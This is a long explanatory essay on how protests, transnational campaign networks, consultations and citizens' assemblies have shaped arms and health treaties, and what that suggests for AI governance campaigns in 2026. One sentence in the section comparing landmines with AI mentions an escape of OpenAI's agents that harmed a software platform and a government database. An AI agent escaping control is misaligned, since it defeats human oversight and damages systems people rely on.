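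Ford's account also has a gap, because the American deployments and the protests happened together and nobody can observe how Gorbachev would have behaved if only one had occurred. Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues denied that American military strength had intimidated them, but they had obvious reasons to deny it. It seems likely that protest led the Reagan administration to negotiate earlier and committed it to an offer it might not otherwise have made, while the new missiles and the change of leadership in Moscow made the Soviet Union willing to accept. The protests in Western Europe probably contributed more to the INF Treaty than the American freeze campaign, because the zero option was mainly a response to them.

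### Open and closed governments

Protest can also put unequal pressure on the two sides of a negotiation, because an elected government has to worry about mass protests, while a dictatorship can arrest protesters before their movement grows. In 1980 the Soviet authorities sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov, their best-known critic of the arms race, into internal exile. Ford argues that anti-nuclear protest therefore weakened the democracies but not their rivals.

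Soviet leaders saw the advantage and funded the World Peace Council, an international body that praised Soviet policy and condemned NATO's. Their intelligence services also secretly passed money to Western peace groups. In 1978, after a campaign that the Soviet Union had encouraged, President Jimmy Carter put off producing the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill with radiation while doing less damage to buildings. The Soviet government did not have to give up anything in return.

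Defenders of the freeze reply that campaigners demanded the same of both sides. They petitioned the Soviet mission as well as the American one, and a president could have accepted the demand without disarming alone. Defenders can also cite Gorbachev, who met Western campaigners regularly and halted Soviet nuclear tests for a time on their advice. Protest abroad can therefore influence a closed government, but this seems to depend heavily on who leads it, since Brezhnev had heard much the same arguments and used them mostly as propaganda.

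Even when protesters demand action from both governments, they can weaken the bargaining position of the more open country. If its voters are impatient for a deal and the other country's citizens cannot speak out, the other government can wait for better terms. In Putnam's terms, protest enlarges the open country's win-set, the range of deals it could ratify at home, and its rival can take advantage of that.

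The same imbalance affects campaigns for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because people in China have very little freedom to protest. Ford's objection applies most strongly to American campaigns for the United States to stop first. It applies less to campaigns for limits that begin only when both countries accept inspections, and hardly at all to campaigns for a shared incident hotline, which would not require either side to give up a capability.

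### What rain reveals about protest

It is difficult to tell whether a protest changed people's minds or merely attracted people in places where minds were already changing. Some researchers address this by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it falls on a particular day has little to do with local politics, so the two groups of places are roughly comparable.

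Suppose rallies in dry towns attract 400 more people on average than rallies in similar rainy towns, and the party the protesters favour later gets 800 more votes in the dry towns. If the weather affected the election only through attendance, each extra protester brought in two extra votes.

Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used this method in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). They studied the rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009 by the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Where the weather was good, more people turned out, the local movement became stronger, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Each additional protester added well over one Republican vote. Members of Congress from those districts also voted more conservatively.

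The method assumes that rain affects the result only through the protests. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has found nearly 200 other variables that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might distort the comparison. This is less of a problem for a single day's rainfall than for a whole season's, but it is a reason to treat the exact figures as approximate.

The Tea Party may also have been unusual. Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons examined 14 American protest movements from 2017 to 2022 in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024). Most caused a surge of interest online but had no detectable effect on political attitudes or voting intentions. The exception was the 2020 protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd, which changed views on racial discrimination and gained votes for the Democrats.

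None of these studies concerns a treaty, and the Tea Party had a sympathetic party to vote for and an election the following year.

### Disruption and the 3.5 per cent rule

Small groups often try to make up for their size by being harder to ignore, but the evidence suggests that violence can work against them. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic vote share was later 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher in counties near nonviolent protests. Using differences in rainfall to isolate their effect, Wasow estimated that violent protests in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans.

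In survey experiments by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues, people became less supportive of a movement after reading that its protesters had blocked traffic or damaged property. But later experiments by some of the same researchers found that a group with radical tactics can increase support for a moderate group with the same aims by making it look more reasonable. Researchers call this a radical flank effect.

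Insulate Britain, whose members blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, may be an example of an unpopular protest that helped its cause. The public disliked the blockades, and the group itself said they had failed. But Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credits them with making insulation a much more prominent issue and helping moderate groups win policy changes, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* However, energy prices were rising sharply at the time and would have drawn attention to insulation anyway.

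AI campaigners have begun to test these limits. In 2025 a few went on hunger strike, including one man who spent a week outside the London offices of Google DeepMind. Later that year OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat, and the campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Moderates need to be numerous and visible to benefit from the presence of radicals, and in a movement this small, the public may not distinguish between the two.

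Activists also quote the claim that no government can withstand a challenge from 3.5 per cent of its population. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth made this claim after studying campaigns between 1900 and 2006 with Maria Stephan. Every campaign in their data that reached that level of participation at its peak had succeeded. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain's 2011 uprising, and warned against treating the figure as a law.

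Mobilising 3.5 per cent of the population is a poor target for a treaty campaign. The figure comes from Chenoweth and Stephan's study of attempts to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory, which left out campaigns for reform. A ruler can fall when soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying. Twelve million Americans, about 3.5 per cent of the population, might bring their own government to the negotiating table, but the Chinese government does not depend on their obedience. The figure can also make smaller protests look more hopeless than they are. The anti-nuclear rally in New York in 1982 involved about 0.4 per cent of Americans, and the White House was alarmed well before it took place.

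### The AI protests of 2026

Protests over AI are still tiny by comparison. The table gives the organisers' larger figure for London, which includes people who came only to a discussion after the protest.

| Protest | People | Share of the country's population |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 12 June 1982 | Nearly 1,000,000 | About 1 in 230 |
| London, February 2026 | 500 | About 1 in 140,000 |
| Berlin, 1 November 2026 | 90 | About 1 in 930,000 |

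The London march drew about 300 people at its peak and was the largest AI protest Britain had seen, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about the technology. The two groups led the crowd past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google.

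The London marchers had little in common except a wish to slow AI down. Some feared human extinction, while others were angry about data centres or about companies copying illustrators' work. This variety could help the movement grow, as it did for the freeze campaign, which brought together Catholic bishops and trade unions. But the freeze campaigners had one demand, whereas a politician watching the march could not have known whether to propose a treaty, a copyright law or tighter planning rules.

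The Berlin rally had a clearer purpose. PauseAI's German branch held it at the Brandenburg Gate the day before a government summit on digital policy. According to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), the protesters wanted Germany to start negotiating with other EU countries and partners such as Britain on an agreement to pause the most powerful AI systems. The group pointed out that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had signed the September declaration on frontier AI, and that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had proposed an international supervisory body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both had acted weeks before the rally, so it cannot have influenced them. The group has been in touch with more than 100 parliamentary offices since January, and that work might have influenced them, but there is no evidence that it did.

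The French group Pause IA called a march through Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty. Boero (2026) described the route as symbolic in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*. The march addressed both pivotal states, as the freeze petitions had, although neither government answers to French voters. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules five days later, and his talks with Xi that week continued a dialogue begun before the march.

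Nobody appears to have documented a change in government policy that resulted from these protests. If officials reacted privately, it could take years to find out. Much of the evidence that the freeze campaign worried the White House comes from internal memos, which Maar and Peterson read decades later in Reagan's archives.

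## Building a campaign across countries

French campaigners can't vote in American elections, but they can work with Americans who do, and with people in smaller countries whose governments might help start negotiations. Six organisations founded the best-known network of this kind, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), in 1992. By the end of 1997, it had more than 1,000 member groups in about 60 countries, and more than 120 governments had signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

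### From six organisations to a thousand

The idea came from aid workers and doctors in Cambodia, Afghanistan and elsewhere who kept treating civilians who had lost limbs to mines left over from wars. In November 1991 an American veterans' foundation and Medico International, a German aid group, asked the activist Jody Williams to coordinate a campaign. Williams had just spent 11 fruitless years trying to change US policy in Central America, according to *Nobel Peace Prize 1997* (Maclean's, 1997). In October 1992 the two organisations and four others, including Human Rights Watch, issued a joint call to end the use, production, trade and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. They also asked governments to spend more on clearing mines and helping victims.

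Groups that supported the call were free to campaign for it however they liked. The ICBL had no secretariat or central office. In *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, Williams (1999) described this as a deliberate choice to stop members from leaving the work to headquarters. The campaign's meetings produced action plans that always named who would do each task, according to a campaign statement published by Human Rights Watch (2011). Williams kept members informed mostly by fax and telephone, and found that people treated a fax as more urgent than a letter. The network did not fully switch to email until 1996.

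The campaign got its first result almost at once, in October 1992, when the United States suspended exports of anti-personnel mines for a year under a measure sponsored by Senator Patrick Leahy. Congress later extended the moratorium. American companies exported few mines by then, so the measure cost them little, but campaigners elsewhere could ask their own governments to match it. In 1993 French activists persuaded their government to request a review of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which regulated mines without banning them. Belgium passed the first national ban in 1995.

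In Canada, a coalition of churches, aid agencies and disarmament groups called Mines Action Canada lobbied the foreign ministry. An official there told Maclean's that a predecessor had handed over the landmines file saying, "Here's a real loser." The defence department considered mines indispensable. The coalition kept finding weaknesses in the government's arguments, and the foreign ministry began questioning the military about them. The official gave the coalition most of the credit for the change in Canada's thinking.

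Survivors often made the case for a ban on landmines to delegates and the public. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, travelled abroad to campaign and helped accept the ICBL's Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. Two American survivors, Jerry White and Ken Rutherford, founded a network that lobbied for the treaty to include help for victims. Survivors could explain what a mine does to a body without knowing military doctrine, and a general who defended the weapon had to do so in front of them. Diana, Princess of Wales, drew far more reporters when she visited victims in Angola and Bosnia in 1997, after the campaign had been running for more than four years.

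### Canada's deadline

The review that France had requested ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996. More than 40 states already supported a total ban, but the CCW required consensus, so governments agreed only to tighter restrictions, according to Maresca (1998), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross.

Campaigners had prepared an alternative while the talks were still under way. From January 1996 they invited delegates from governments that favoured a ban to a series of lunches, timed to avoid interrupting the official sessions. Nine countries came to the first lunch, 13 to the second and 17 to the last. Some campaigners worried that the governments would take over the process and weaken it. At the last meeting, the Canadian delegates offered to host a conference of states that wanted a ban.

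Fifty governments took part in that conference in Ottawa in October 1996, and 24 more sent observers. They had expected to agree on a declaration and a list of next steps. In his closing speech, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy challenged them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty. *The Ottawa Process*, a guide to the lessons for campaign groups, records that the campaigners gave him a standing ovation, while diplomats complained. They doubted that moving so fast was wise and disliked Canada acting alone. But the governments had just declared that they wanted a ban. The Canadian official said the deadline also forced them to choose between their foreign ministries and their defence establishments.

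Austria drafted the treaty, and 89 countries completed it in Oslo in September 1997. Negotiators could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, and campaigners attended as observers. The United States asked for a nine-year delay and an exemption for South Korea, where it had 37,000 troops. It got neither and stayed out, as did Russia and China. The treaty bans the use, production, trade and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines, and gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. Williams listed its gaps in a speech reproduced in RFK Human Rights' *Protection from landmines and non-violence*. For example, members may keep some mines for training, and the treaty does not directly bind rebel groups.

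Volunteers gathered signatures, marched, wrote to legislators and kept local newspapers interested. Paid staff at the larger organisations investigated where armies had laid mines, analysed draft clauses and got to know diplomats. Williams considered these personal relationships at least as important as email. Only governments could call a conference, choose its voting rules and sign the treaty. Williams accepted that the treaty would have remained "a utopian dream" without governments committed to it.

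### Tobacco: helping delegations keep up

Health campaigners faced richer opponents when governments began negotiating a tobacco treaty at the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2000. They formed the Framework Convention Alliance, which had more than 200 member groups in 100 countries by 2005 and later grew to more than 500. The American group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) ran the alliance's permanent secretariat.

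The alliance helped delegates most by keeping them informed. Huber and Arendt-Manning (2025), in *WHO FCTC*, describe how its members briefed delegates, offered them expert advice and published a newsletter every day of the negotiations. If a small country sent one doctor from its health ministry and three working groups met at the same time, the doctor could attend only one but might learn about the other two from the newsletter. Members also met daily to agree on what they would say, so that delegates from different regions heard the same message.

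Huber was the alliance's first director and may overstate its role. But Gregory Jacob, a member of the American delegation who disagreed with many of the alliance's positions, wrote that campaign groups had "exerted tremendous influence" on the talks and that much of their information was accurate.

The newsletter also embarrassed governments by giving a Dirty Ashtray award to delegations the alliance thought were weakening the treaty. It gave an Orchid award to those the alliance admired. The practice has lasted, and Mexico won an Orchid in November 2025, according to ASH's *Mexico Wins Orchid Award from Global Alliance for Tobacco Control*, which uses the alliance's current name.

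Campaigners could also show who was behind some of the opposition, because American lawsuits in the 1990s had forced cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* uses such documents to trace how the companies worked through the International Tobacco Growers' Association. The companies hoped the association would persuade governments to ask for a study of the treaty's economic effects, which would have delayed the negotiations. The association also commissioned a hostile review of the World Bank's work on tobacco. A delegate who knew this would be more skeptical of an appeal on behalf of poor farmers. The finished treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests.

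The alliance worked with African, Caribbean and Pacific governments, as well as India, Thailand, Canada and New Zealand, against tobacco-producing states that wanted a weak treaty. The landmine campaigners had left the CCW, but these governments could negotiate within the WHO, partly because its assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote. After the assembly adopted the tobacco treaty in 2003, alliance members went door to door at the UN missions in New York to ask for signatures. They later ran workshops in every WHO region and gave small grants to local groups working for ratification.

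The treaty took effect in 2005 and now has 183 parties, including the European Union. The United States signed but never ratified it. Most members have been slow to carry out its measures. Huber and Arendt-Manning blame this mainly on the industry and a shortage of money.

The alliance also relied partly on governments. *State Support*, a commentary on global health networks, argues that governments funded the WHO in the 1990s and directed it to help create a coalition of campaign groups because they wanted the treaty to succeed. Brazil and Thailand, which had made progress against smoking at home, saw a chance to gain influence abroad. This makes it hard to tell how much the alliance influenced governments and how much governments used it to influence one another.

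### Decisions a new network has to make

Open membership suited the ICBL because its demand was so simple that a group was very unlikely to join by mistake. The tobacco alliance needed to be more careful, since a growers' association that claimed to speak for farmers could have joined on the industry's behalf. A network on AI would have to decide whether to admit groups that take money from AI companies, and companies that say they want regulation. Strict rules protect the network's reputation but may exclude people who know how the technology works.

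Both coalitions set common demands and let members choose how to pursue them at home. In Cambodia, Buddhist monks marched against landmines, while Canadians argued with civil servants. This works only if members can agree on the demands. The tobacco treaty has no explicit clause on whether health measures take priority over trade rules. *International Trade Versus Public Health During the FCTC Negotiations, 1999-2003* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2011) attributes the gap to a political compromise and to disagreement among health advocates.

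A coalition can split when governments offer part of what it wants. Suppose it is asking for a moratorium on advanced AI, and several governments offer mandatory safety testing instead. Some members would welcome the progress, while others would call it a betrayal. The coalition could agree beforehand on the least it would accept, but if that leaked, negotiators would have no reason to offer more. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) refused the exemptions the United States wanted and stayed united long enough to get its treaty. Soon afterwards, in a paper for JCIE, a Japanese policy institute, Ann Florini mentioned reports of competing agendas within the campaign.

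A network that depends on one foundation for money may avoid positions the foundation dislikes, and may collapse if the foundation loses interest. Opponents can also use the connection to discredit it. After the tobacco alliance gave New Zealand a Dirty Ashtray in 2025, the industry trade magazine Tobacco Reporter quoted critics in *GATC Awards at COP11 Draw Criticism*. They pointed out that the country has one of the world's lowest smoking rates, and called the alliance "Bloomberg-funded", a reference to the American billionaire Michael Bloomberg. A network with thousands of small donors would be harder to attack in this way.

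Groups from rich countries can also end up running a campaign about harm that happens mostly elsewhere. The ICBL's six founders were all American or western European. They added the Afghan and Cambodian campaigns to the steering committee in 1996, and campaigns from South Africa and Kenya in 1997, when the treaty was nearly finished. Cost was part of the problem, because groups in poorer countries could not afford the fax and telephone bills that a Washington office could. The tobacco alliance also relied on Western money, although a 2005 study quoted by Huber and Arendt-Manning found that members fiercely debated how to spend it.

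Some critics doubt that including more groups solves the problem. In *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, Anderson (2000) disputed the popular view that the landmine campaign had made international law more democratic. Nobody elects campaign groups, and Anderson saw their work with diplomats as mainly a conversation between international elites. Defenders can answer that campaigners could not adopt a treaty themselves, and that each government still had to ratify it under its own constitution. That answer is weaker where the government is unelected. Campaigners can be more confident that they speak for the people most affected if those people help write the demand, rather than only telling their stories after others have settled it.

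### Why landmines were easier than AI

Landmines killed about 10,000 civilians a year in the 1990s and maimed another 14,000, according to Maclean's. Campaigners against landmines could show a photograph of an injured child next to the kind of weapon that had caused the injury, but AI campaigners rarely have anything so direct to show.

*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence by the research group Social Change Lab, argued that AI's dangers felt too abstract for a mass movement and that no disaster had yet united people with separate complaints about it. The escape of OpenAI's agents a year later came closer to such an event, but the best-known harm was to a software platform and a government database, and campaigners cannot easily rally the public around either.

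Armies could also give up mines without losing much. In a 1996 Red Cross study, former military officers questioned how useful mines had been in past wars, and that year 15 retired American commanders publicly told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. Governments do not always agree, and several of Russia's European neighbours have since left the treaty. But few officials in the 1990s thought mines would decide who led the world, as Trump and many others now say AI will. AI also has valuable civilian uses, unlike mines.

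The industry was also weak. Dozens of companies and state factories made mines, which often cost only a few dollars each and were a minor product for most of them. AI campaigners face some of the richest companies in history, so tobacco is a closer comparison in this respect. *The FCTC Turns 10*, a review of the tobacco treaty's first decade, notes that a handful of companies dominate the market, which makes them easier to identify and regulate but also gives them enormous resources. Governments could keep cigarette companies out of health policy because officials did not need them to explain what smoking does. Much of the expertise on advanced AI is inside the companies that build it, so governments would lose more by shutting them out.

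A landmine treaty can also do a lot of good without the great powers. If Mozambique joins and clears the mines from its fields, its farmers are safer whether or not the United States signs. But a country that bans the development of dangerous AI at home is still exposed to systems built abroad.

AI campaigners have some advantages. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, concluded that security campaigns need uncertainty about policy, a chance to redefine the issue, substantial resources and strategic partners. Governments are uncertain about AI. Some of the people building AI have publicly warned about it, whereas the International Campaign to Ban Landmines had to find its own experts.

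### The AI networks of 2026

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition against autonomous weapons, has the structure most like the ICBL's. It has more than 250 member organisations in about 70 countries. Mary Wareham, who worked on the landmine treaty in Oslo, coordinated it for its first several years. It has not won a treaty in thirteen years, so a large membership is not enough to secure one.

Groups concerned with the most capable AI models organise in several other ways. PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, recruits volunteers into national groups that run their own protests and lobbying. PauseAI US is legally separate from the international organisation. ControlAI relies more on paid staff. Humans in Control, founded in the United States in January 2026, aims for a verifiable international agreement in the long term but is organising there first. Its staff train volunteers to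 lead teams, which recruit more people, especially in states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. It accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives.

Other campaigns are mainly lists of signatures. The table includes their numbers with the rest, but counts of signatories, protesters and member organisations measure very different things.

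| Campaign | Who takes part | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ICBL in 1997, for comparison | Organisations, many in national campaigns | More than 1,000 |
| Stop Killer Robots | Organisations | More than 250 |
| PauseAI | Volunteers in national groups | About 300 at the peak of its joint march in London, 90 at its Berlin rally |
| ControlAI | Staff, supporters and lawmakers | More than 155 lawmakers in Britain and Canada |
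| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Signatories | More than 70 organisations and 200 prominent people |
| Moratorium call of September 2026 | Signatories | More than 60 organisations and experts |

An organisation can sign a statement and do nothing more, while the ICBL expected every member to take part in some way. The AI campaigns also disagree more about what to ask for, but they could work together on a shared demand, such as compulsory reporting of serious incidents, and pursue their other demands separately.

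Western Europe and North America dominate the best-known of these campaigns, apart from Stop Killer Robots, though the Nigerian group Media Rights Agenda joined the moratorium call. It is also less clear who speaks for the people most affected. Kenyan workers who label data for AI companies can describe harm they have already suffered, but nobody has special standing to speak about a catastrophe that would affect everyone. China is the largest gap in the campaigns' reach. Campaigners abroad can work through governments that Chinese leaders want to please, a version of the boomerang pattern, or encourage contact between Chinese and foreign scientists.

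The landmine campaigners began their lunches in Geneva with nine governments that already wanted a ban. The 22 countries behind the September 2026 declaration on frontier AI have promised much less. A network with members in most of those countries could ask each government the same question at the same time, such as whether it would attend a conference to draft common rules on testing, then publish the answers side by side.

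## Official consultations and citizens' assemblies

Governments ask for the public's views by publishing a plan and inviting comments, or by bringing together a few dozen people chosen by lot to study a question and advise on it. Participating takes far less work than building a campaign network in 60 countries, but officials normally decide what to ask and what to do with the answers.

The International Association for Public Participation, a professional body, grades these exercises on a five-step scale by how much say the public gets:

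- Inform: officials explain the problem and the options.
- Consult: they ask for feedback.
- Involve: they work with the public throughout, so that its concerns shape the options.
- Collaborate: the public helps to draw up the options and to choose between them.
- Empower: the public makes the final decision.

### Calls for comment

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares national calls for comment on AI in three countries. Australia asked how to make AI safe and responsible, the United States asked about powerful models that anyone can download and modify, and Colombia asked about a national plan for adopting AI ethically.

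| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for | About two months in 2023 | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Share from private individuals | 36% of those published | 74% | 1% |
| Evidence that officials used them | A report linking concerns to planned steps | None beyond saying they had listened | A statement that comments had improved the plan, with no changes marked |

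Australia heard from roughly one person or organisation per 50,000 inhabitants, Colombia from one per 700,000 and the United States from one per million. More than half of the Colombian respondents were academics. Colombia's ministry released its draft only two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the call, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The US agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australia also held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Its consultation coincided with an official report on Robodebt, an automated system that had unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients, which may have made Australians more willing to respond.

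Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none had really changed its policy in response. This seems a little harsh on Australia, whose officials discussed individual submissions, including one from an anonymous member of the public, and set up a temporary expert group after respondents asked for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno also relied mainly on what governments published or told them, so they could have missed changes that officials never recorded.

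A consultation that draws more comments does not necessarily have more influence. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) reports that the White House received more than 8,700 comments on its plan for AI in 2025. But President Trump had ordered officials to pursue American dominance in AI before they asked for comments, so respondents could suggest ways to reach that goal but had little chance of replacing it.

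Comments carry more weight when the law requires officials to deal with them. An American agency that proposes a binding regulation must consider the comments it receives, and a court can strike the regulation down if the agency ignored a serious objection. Neither American call for comments on AI concerned a binding regulation. Where such a duty exists, non-specialists can help most by supplying facts that officials lack, such as how often call centre staff have to correct their chatbot.

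### The European Citizens' Initiative

Through the European Citizens' Initiative, a million people in the European Union can also ask the European Commission, which proposes nearly all EU laws, to propose a new one. The Commission's official guide explains the procedure.

To start a European Citizens' Initiative, at least seven EU citizens living in seven different member countries register a request for the European Commission to propose a law. The Commission takes two to four months to check, among other things, that it has the power to propose that law. The organisers then have 12 months to collect a million signatures, including a minimum number in at least seven countries. Each country's minimum is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the total number of seats (Franzoso, 2025, *Assessing the potential and challenges of the European Citizens' Initiative*). Parliament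 has 720 seats, so the minimum is 69,120 signatures in Germany, which has 96 seats, and 4,320 in Malta, which has six.

Fewer than 40,000 signatures would meet the national minimums in the seven countries where they are lowest, so reaching a million overall is usually harder. Franzoso found that campaigns did better when they concentrated on a few populous countries. Right2Water, the first campaign to succeed, collected more than 1.2 million signatures in Germany alone, helped by a comedian who talked about it on television.

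Once national authorities have verified the signatures and the organisers have submitted them, the Commission must meet the organisers within a month. The organisers can present their case at a public hearing in the European Parliament within three months, and within six months the Commission must say what it will do and why. The EU's highest court has confirmed that the Commission does not have to propose a law.

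The European Commission has registered 136 initiatives and answered 14, though organisers of some of the others are still collecting signatures. Right2Water received its answer in March 2014, and the EU adopted a stronger drinking water law in December 2020. Campaigners who wanted to ban the weedkiller glyphosate got a rule that companies' food safety studies must be public, but no ban. More than five years after answering an initiative against caged farming, the Commission was still describing reviews that would inform future decisions. The Commission credits the initiatives with all these results, but it has an interest in crediting them generously and might have made some of the changes anyway.

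An initiative can also concern an international agreement. In 2017 an EU court overturned the Commission's refusal to register one against a trade deal with the United States. The European Commission reported that organisers submitted another in November 2026, calling for the EU to suspend its association agreement with Israel. Campaigners could therefore ask the Commission to seek a mandate to negotiate an AI treaty, though collecting and checking the signatures and waiting for an answer can easily take two years.

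On 6 October 2026 the Commission registered an initiative called "Creation of a European Digital Space (.IA) for Sovereign AI Governance". In *Reclaim the Future*, Ballarin (2026) used the Commission's forum to look for people to help launch another initiative, on democratic control of AI and international cooperation, which had not yet been registered. Ballarin, who works in IT, had two co-organisers in March and still lacked the required seven in August. When a law student asked about the proposal's legal basis, Ballarin admitted struggling with the answer. A network that already has national groups and a lawyer would find it easier to recruit organisers and identify a legal basis.

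### Getting into UN meetings and AI summits

Campaign groups that want to attend UN meetings regularly can apply for consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets them enter UN premises, speak at various meetings and organise events. A committee of 19 governments reviews the applications and recommends few of them. In March 2026 it was considering 237 new applications and 381 deferred ones, according to VNGOC's *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (2026). VNGOC, a committee of drug policy groups, joined 125 other organisations in complaining that some applicants had waited for years despite answering every question. The approval rate fell to a record low of 5 per cent at the UN committee's last session of the year, according to ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session*. A new group can often avoid the wait by joining the delegation of one that already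 has status.

The UN made it easier to attend its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It asked participants from campaign groups for identification and a letter from their organisation. It did not admit anyone attending purely as an individual, but people without an organisation could watch online. More than 3,000 people from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

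Civil society also sent more of the written suggestions before the meeting than any other group, and over half of all suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The organisers planned for each thematic session to have one co-chair from a government and one from outside government, according to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*.

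Five civil society coalitions were less satisfied with the meeting itself. They wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that groups had few opportunities to engage directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, especially for people from poorer countries, and for two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also wanted the co-chairs' summary to call for bans or moratoriums on some uses of AI, including mass biometric surveillance, though such a call would not have been binding even if the co-chairs had agreed to it. The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Campaigners who want an item on its agenda will need to approach the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, well before then.

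In a separate series of AI summits, each host sets its own rules on who may attend. About 100 people took part at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and more than 1,000 in Paris in 2025. India recorded 600,000 participants in February 2026, at the first summit that was not by invitation only. But *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that civil society organisations could not join the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

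Some groups held their own events alongside the summit. According to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*, one that the summit's organisers recognised as an official satellite event drew over 400 people from governments, companies and civil society. People who stayed at home could use PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* to sign a petition or email policymakers in 13 countries before their delegations left. This was probably a better use of their time than travelling to Delhi, because delegations usually arrive with instructions already written.

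Groups can try to influence those instructions at home, but they often have no official way to do so. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found working arrangements for involving civil society in AI governance in only 36 of 135 countries.

### How a citizens' assembly works

Most of these routes favour people who already follow the subject. A citizens' assembly is an attempt to hear from everyone else. DemocracyNext, a research group that promotes such assemblies, describes them as randomly selected and broadly representative groups that meet to weigh evidence. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, held one on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. A typical assembly goes through six steps:

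1. Selection by lot. Organisers invite thousands of people at random. For the Swiss assembly, the national statistics office supplied 7,000 addresses, balanced by age and sex, according to the EPFL AI Center.
2. Balancing the sample. Most people decline, so organisers hold a second draw among those who accept, to match the population on traits such as age, education and region.
3. Evidence. Members read a briefing and question specialists and campaigners who disagree with one another.
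4. Facilitated discussion. Members talk in small groups, where a moderator makes sure that the most confident do not dominate.
5. Recommendations. Members draft proposals and vote on them. The 40 Swiss members produced 20, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.
6. Official reply. The authority that called the assembly accepts or rejects each proposal and gives reasons. Since a university centre organised the Swiss assembly, a reply depended on whether officials chose to give one.

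The second draw matters because volunteers are not typical of the population. Suppose 350 people accept an invitation and 210 of them (60 per cent) have degrees, compared with 40 per cent of the population. An assembly of 40 would reserve 16 places for graduates and 24 for everyone else. A volunteer without a degree would have a 17 per cent chance of a place (24 out of 140), against 8 per cent for a graduate (16 out of 210). The draw corrects only for characteristics that organisers measure. If people who distrust experts ignore the invitation, the second draw will not correct for their absence unless organisers ask volunteers about trust.

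### Assemblies that cross borders

Organisers have adapted this method to international questions in several ways.

| Trial | Participants | Time | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Wide Views on Global Warming, 2009 | About 4,000 people in 38 countries | One day | Votes on common questions, and short recommendations |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 people from 49 countries | About 68 hours online | A declaration for the Glasgow climate summit |
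| Citizens' panels of the Conference on the Future of Europe, 2021–22 | Four panels of 200 | Three weekends each | Recommendations to EU institutions |
| Global assembly on climate and food, 2026 | 105 people | 42 hours online | Deliberations ended in March |

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that ran consultations on science policy, coordinated the World Wide Views consultation three months before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. Its partners gathered groups of about 100 people chosen to reflect their country's diversity. Every group received the same information and voted on the same questions, so organisers could compare countries. However, participants had only one session to write their own proposals. About nine in ten participants thought it urgent for governments to reach a deal in Copenhagen, but the summit ended without a binding treaty.

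The Global Assembly of 2021 gave members more time. Organisers chose 100 points on a world map by lottery, weighted towards populous areas. Local groups recruited candidates near each point, and a second lottery selected the members. Interpreters and local hosts helped them take part. Members presented their declaration at the Glasgow summit, but negotiators had no duty to respond, and nobody appears to have traced any part of the summit's outcome to it. Organisers used a similar lottery for the 2026 assembly and slightly over-represented regions threatened by climate change, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective*.

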